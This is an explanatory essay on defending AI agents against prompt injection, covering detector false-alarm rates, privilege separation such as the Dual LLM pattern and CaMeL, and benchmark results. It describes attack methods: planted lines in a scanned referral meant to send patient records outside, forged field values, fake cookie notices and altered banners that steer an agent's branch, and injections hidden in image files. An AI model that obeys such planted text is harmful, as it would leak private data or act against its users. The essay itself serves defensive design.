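### When attacks are rare

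Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because most screens are harmless. Take an illustrative case in which one screenshot in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean screens. Among a million screenshots:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Clean screenshots | 999,900 | 19,998 |

Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms are real, or about one in 210. In general, if r is the share of screenshots with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

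dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

With SnapGuard's 66% detection rate and 14% false-alarm rate, the same calculation gives about one real attack in every 2,100 alarms. For half the alarms in the first example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean screenshot in 10,500. A test with 948 clean images is too small to establish a rate that low, even for GPT-4o, whose false-alarm rate was rounded to zero.

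Whether this matters depends on what an alarm does. If it sends the screenshot to a slower check, 200 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable. If it interrupts the clerk, the clerk will soon click through the warnings without reading them, including the correct one. The system could also act on an alarm only when the agent is about to send data or make a payment, which would require limits on the agent's actions as well as a detector.

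A screenshot detector also has no effect on images that reach the model by another route. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reported on security research in which a seemingly harmless image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. A person reviewing a code submission that includes such a file will probably focus on the code and may approve the image without opening it, but the coding assistant may well open it. Teams that use these assistants therefore need to check the images in a submission too, even those that don't affect how the program runs.

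## Privilege separation: limiting what image text can cause

If a detector misses an attack, only the model's judgment stops the agent from doing what the attacker wrote. Privilege separation splits a system so that the part reading untrusted content cannot choose or trigger actions. The idea comes from operating systems, where a program with full rights hands risky work to helper programs that have few rights. An injected instruction may still mislead the reading part, but that part cannot carry it out. This works without blurring, masking or transcribing the image, so the model can still read all the text the task needs.

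A simple version needs only one model, which loses its tools no later than when it first reads outside content. If the application locks the tools even slightly late, an injected call can get through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, when the tools are locked in time, injected text can't leak anything the task itself wouldn't have revealed. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call. The drawback is that the model can't act on what it has read, so after reading a referral form it couldn't request the scan.

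### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models to get around this. A privileged model, here called the planner, takes the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model, here called the reading model, handles untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

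If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1, have the reading model summarize variable 1, store the result as variable 2, and show variable 2 to the user. The planner receives only the variable names, never the email or the summary. As the one exception, Willison allows the reading model to pass the planner a choice from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them.

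Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap in this pattern. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can therefore make it return a different one, so that the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

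DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before either model reads any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function written for that tool) checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow trusted recipients and ask the user about any others.

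CaMeL therefore stops outside text from adding a step to the plan, and it keeps outside values from reaching a sensitive tool unless a policy or the user allows it.

### A scanned referral form

Suppose a family doctor faxes a referral to a hospital, and a clerk asks an assistant to enter it and request the scan. Someone has added a line to the form that orders the software to send the patient's full record to an outside address. The planner, which sees only the clerk's request, writes something like this:

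```
form    = get_form(referral_id)
fields  = read(form, patient_number, date, scan, allergy)
patient = find_patient(fields.patient_number)
request_scan(patient, fields.date, fields.scan, fields.allergy)
```

The reading model, here a vision-language model, receives the image and must fill in four fields.

| Field | Permitted values | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| Patient number | A whole number | 4481207 |
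| Date | Three whole numbers | 12, 11, 2026 |
| Requested scan | CT, MRI, ultrasound or X-ray | CT |
| Allergy to contrast agent | Yes, no or not stated | Yes |

(A contrast agent is a substance that makes blood vessels and organs show up better on a scan.)

These restrictions follow *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025). Their reading model can send its planner only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list. They bar free text because it could contain an instruction, and they limit the length of lists so that nobody can spell out a message in numbers. In one of their test systems, a shopping agent receives only scores from 0 to 10 for how relevant and how favorable each product review is, not the review itself. Attack success fell to zero in all three systems they built.

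Suppose the planted line fools the reading model completely. The model can't send the record, because it has no email tool. If it writes the planted line into the "requested scan" field, the software rejects the answer because it isn't one of the four scans. The planner never sees the form, and its program contains no step that sends anything outside the hospital. The planted line can at most spoil the form's data, and the clerk may have to enter the referral by hand. By contrast, the prompt instruction against unnecessary tool calls left the decision to GPT-5.5.

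A real referral also gives a reason for the scan, usually in a few sentences. The interpreter can copy these into the hospital's system without showing them to the planner. But it may copy the planted order along with them, and another AI assistant might read it months later while summarizing the patient's history. Willison warned about this kind of chaining in 2023. The later assistant would have to treat the stored text as untrusted too.

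### A false answer of the right type

Suppose the forger instead changes the form to say that the patient has no allergies. "No" is a permitted value, so it passes every type check. The forger could get the same result by injecting an instruction for the reading model to answer "no" whatever the form says. A false patient number would also pass the type checks, and the hospital might then scan the wrong person. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave misleading inputs out of their threat model.

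Source tracking can limit the damage. The interpreter tags the "no" as coming from a scanned form, and a policy could block requests for a scan with a contrast agent on that basis alone. However, the tag doesn't show whether the answer is true, because honest and forged forms get the same tag. *Beyond Instruction Override*, the Amazon benchmark mentioned earlier, therefore recommends accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For example, the system could take the type of scan the doctor wants from the form, but the patient's identity only from the hospital's own records.

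For the allergy, the software could compare the form with the patient's record. This is an illustrative rule, not a clinical standard:

| Record | Form | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | No allergy | Assume an allergy and ask |
| No allergy | Allergy | Assume an allergy and ask |
| Nothing recorded | No allergy | Ask |
| No allergy | No allergy | Go ahead |

With this rule, the form can make the hospital more careful than its records suggest, but never less careful. A forger can still delay a scan by inventing an allergy. The rule is weakest in the case in the last row. If the family doctor has just discovered the allergy, the original form may be the only document that mentions it. Once the forger changes that entry, the form matches the outdated record and the software detects no conflict. So the cross-check is least useful when the form contains new information, which is often why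 the doctor sent it.

The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve the action, and how well it protects depends on what they approve. Dongol compares requiring an assistant to get approval for any one message with requiring approval for the exact message. If the approval covers any message, an injected call can use it up to send private data, leaving the user's own message unsent. Approving the exact message prevents this, though an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

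Exact approval doesn't help the clerk spot a false allergy entry, because a request for a CT scan with "allergy: no" looks normal. The approval screen would need to show the entry on the form next to the one in the record. Willison expects people who get too many requests to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible. Asking only when the form and the record conflict, or when the record is blank, would reduce the number of requests.

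### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests by other teams support the security claim but show that CaMeL is much less useful for ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026), which both present competing systems, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, both with and without its policies. The table combines the results for these two models.

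| Test | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *AgentSys* | 0% | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 5 of 622 | 69% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 0 of 588 | 38% |

Teams promoting their own system may not get the best performance from a competitor's. In practice, a user could also approve some of the calls that the policies block, which would recover part of the loss.

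The two banking rows show how much CaMeL's separation of models and its policies each contribute. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Separating the models is enough to stop nearly all of these. In the other 47 combinations, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, and only the policies could reliably block the attack. On this benchmark, the policies stopped very few additional attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. But the benchmark's attacks are mostly attempts to make an agent do something new, and someone attacking CaMeL would instead try to change a value in a planned step.

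CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as without a defense, using GPT-4o on a typical AgentDojo task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents. Protecting each agent separately reduced task success substantially, and protecting the whole group generally reduced it a little more.

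The source tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's interpreter inserts an untrusted value into longer text, the result counts as trusted. They also showed how a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. If the program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable shows that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that several features of Python make such flows hard to analyze in advance, and suggests writing the plans in a purpose-built language.

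### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

Requests like "Follow the instructions on this form" are the hardest for this design, because the planner has to choose the steps without seeing the instructions. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In the tests by Garby and colleagues, the planner got around the restriction by writing a program with a branch for every tool and using the file's contents to select among them. The program was valid, but it gave control back to whoever wrote the file. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way.

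Policies don't fully solve the problem. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever a document demands, and an attacker has replaced the document, the payment still matches the user's request. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adaptive attacks on ten defenses. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content than when the user named the action, even if the content still supplied the details.

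A fixed list of permitted instructions would help with the insurance clerk's penciled notes. The insurer could allow a few instructions, such as converting sums to euros or listing missing documents, and the reading model would report which ones appeared on the page. A claimant who forged a penciled note could then have the sums converted but could not use the note to get the claim approved. The clerk would have to type any other instruction into the prompt.

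Free-text summaries fit better as long as only a person reads them. The reading model writes the summary, the controller displays it, and the planner never sees it. An injected instruction can still make the summary false or insert a request for the reader to paste private text into a website, which Willison notes would work without any tool. The controller should block links and images in the summary, since loading an image from an attacker's server can send private data in the image's address.

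Some tasks can't have a fixed plan because the next step depends on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. It introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent because it depends heavily on its initial plan.

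### Planning for a screen in advance

Screen navigation seems like the worst case for privilege separation, since an agent normally looks at every screenshot before choosing its next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to screen navigation by having the planner write one complete program before any model has seen the screen, with branches for the situations it expects.

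1. Observe: a vision-language model describes the current screen.
2. Verify: a separate model call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns "OK", "FAIL" or "UNKNOWN".
3. Act: the interpreter follows the matching branch. If the branch contains a click, the vision-language model supplies the coordinates.

The plans become long, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 35 of 60 tasks within three tries with this pattern and its accompanying instructions, compared with 11 without them.

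The team tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

| Model operating the screen | Tasks | Solved without separation, one try | Solved with separation, one try | Solved with separation, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 109 | 31 | 62 (five tries) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 60 | 51 | 77 (three tries) |

The paper's main result is that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on the 62 tasks, but on the first try it retained only 28%. The reported improvement for the small model also compares three tries with one, and on the first try separation made the small model slightly worse. Counting a task as solved if any try works assumes that something can pick out the successful try. That may be reasonable for changing a font, but an agent that enters an insurance claim five times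 could create five claims.

The first row is somewhat unfair to the separated system, though, because it covers only the 109 tasks that Claude had already solved without separation and leaves out any that only the separated system could solve. On the other hand, the team limited the undefended agents to 15 steps, and Claude's published score with 50 steps is much higher.

Results depended most on the quality of the planner. With the same model operating the screen, GPT-5 as planner solved 12 of 17 tasks within five tries, while eight other planners solved between 4 and 10. The system used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An alternative design, which consults the planner before every action but hides almost everything on the screen from it, solved about as many tasks but used almost 30 times as many tokens.

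### Choosing between approved branches

An attacker can't add a step to these plans but can influence which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step that dismisses cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake notice and landed on the attacker's site. In another, they altered the pixels of a banner on a medical website. The task called for the site's natural products database, but the vision-language model clicked a link to a particular drug instead and gave a plausible reason.

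The team tried two checks. One compared the model's answer with the page's underlying code and caught 6 of 10 fake notices in a standard type of advertisement. The other added a second model that examined the screenshot, and caught 5 of 10 in a type of advertisement that gives the attacker more control over the code. Both checks missed the altered banner, and they raised false alarms on 4 and 3 of 17 harmless tasks respectively, mostly because they mistook real cookie notices for fake ones.

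The possible harm depends on what the plan already contains. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website with one false answer. To steal money, the attacker would need a user whose task already includes a payment and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the button that confirms the payment.

The guarantee is weaker when an agent clicks on a screen than when it calls named tools. A tool called "send email" always sends email, but a click can log in, delete a file or accept a contract, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker who controls the coordinates can therefore change what a planned click does. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can't judge a click by its coordinates. A claims system could avoid much of this problem by giving the agent named functions for entering a claim and attaching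 a receipt, instead of having it click through forms.

### Are the limits worth the cost?

The main argument for privilege separation is that its limits hold even if the model is fooled. Rewording an attack doesn't help if the attack needs a tool call that isn't in the plan. Ma and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks support this. Five defenses for GPT-4o-mini had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, but only Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, still did once the attacks adapted.

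But an attacker can also change the goal. The attacks in *Beyond Instruction Override* use only tools that the user's task needs and alter a value, such as the size of a refund. They succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defense and 15.4% with Progent, which had almost no effect because the calls looked normal. CaMeL, which also checks where values come from, reduced the rate to 1.3%. But it completed only 13.3% of the harmless tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defense, so the low attack rate may partly reflect how rarely the agent finished a task.

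That loss of flexibility is the most serious objection, but some of it may be specific to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues built a similar agent whose source tracking has machine-checked proofs. With its checks on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's share. It also stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Its plans can explicitly mark an outside value as trusted, which lets it complete more tasks but also let both successful attacks through. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 different tasks. Many office jobs also need little flexibility. The hospital, for example, could use the same four-line plan for every referral.

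Another objection is that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, as CaMeL's developers acknowledge. A hospital with a handful of tools could have its security staff do this once for all its clerks. The work is much harder for a general assistant. Foerster and colleagues point out that the policies cannot be derived automatically and that users differ in what they want to share. The Amazon team wrote CaMeL's policies for its own test environments, and even there most harmless tasks failed.

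Finally, privilege separation doesn't protect the model's answers. If a hospital asks a model only whether a scan shows cancer, there is no tool to take away, and an injected instruction to call the organ healthy works as well as before. Privilege separation was never meant to prevent this, but it can be combined with defenses that are. The hospital could put a warning next to the image or compare the model's answer with an earlier report. In the referral system, such checks would have to cover only a few short fields, and an attack they missed could cause a wrong entry but couldn't steal a record.
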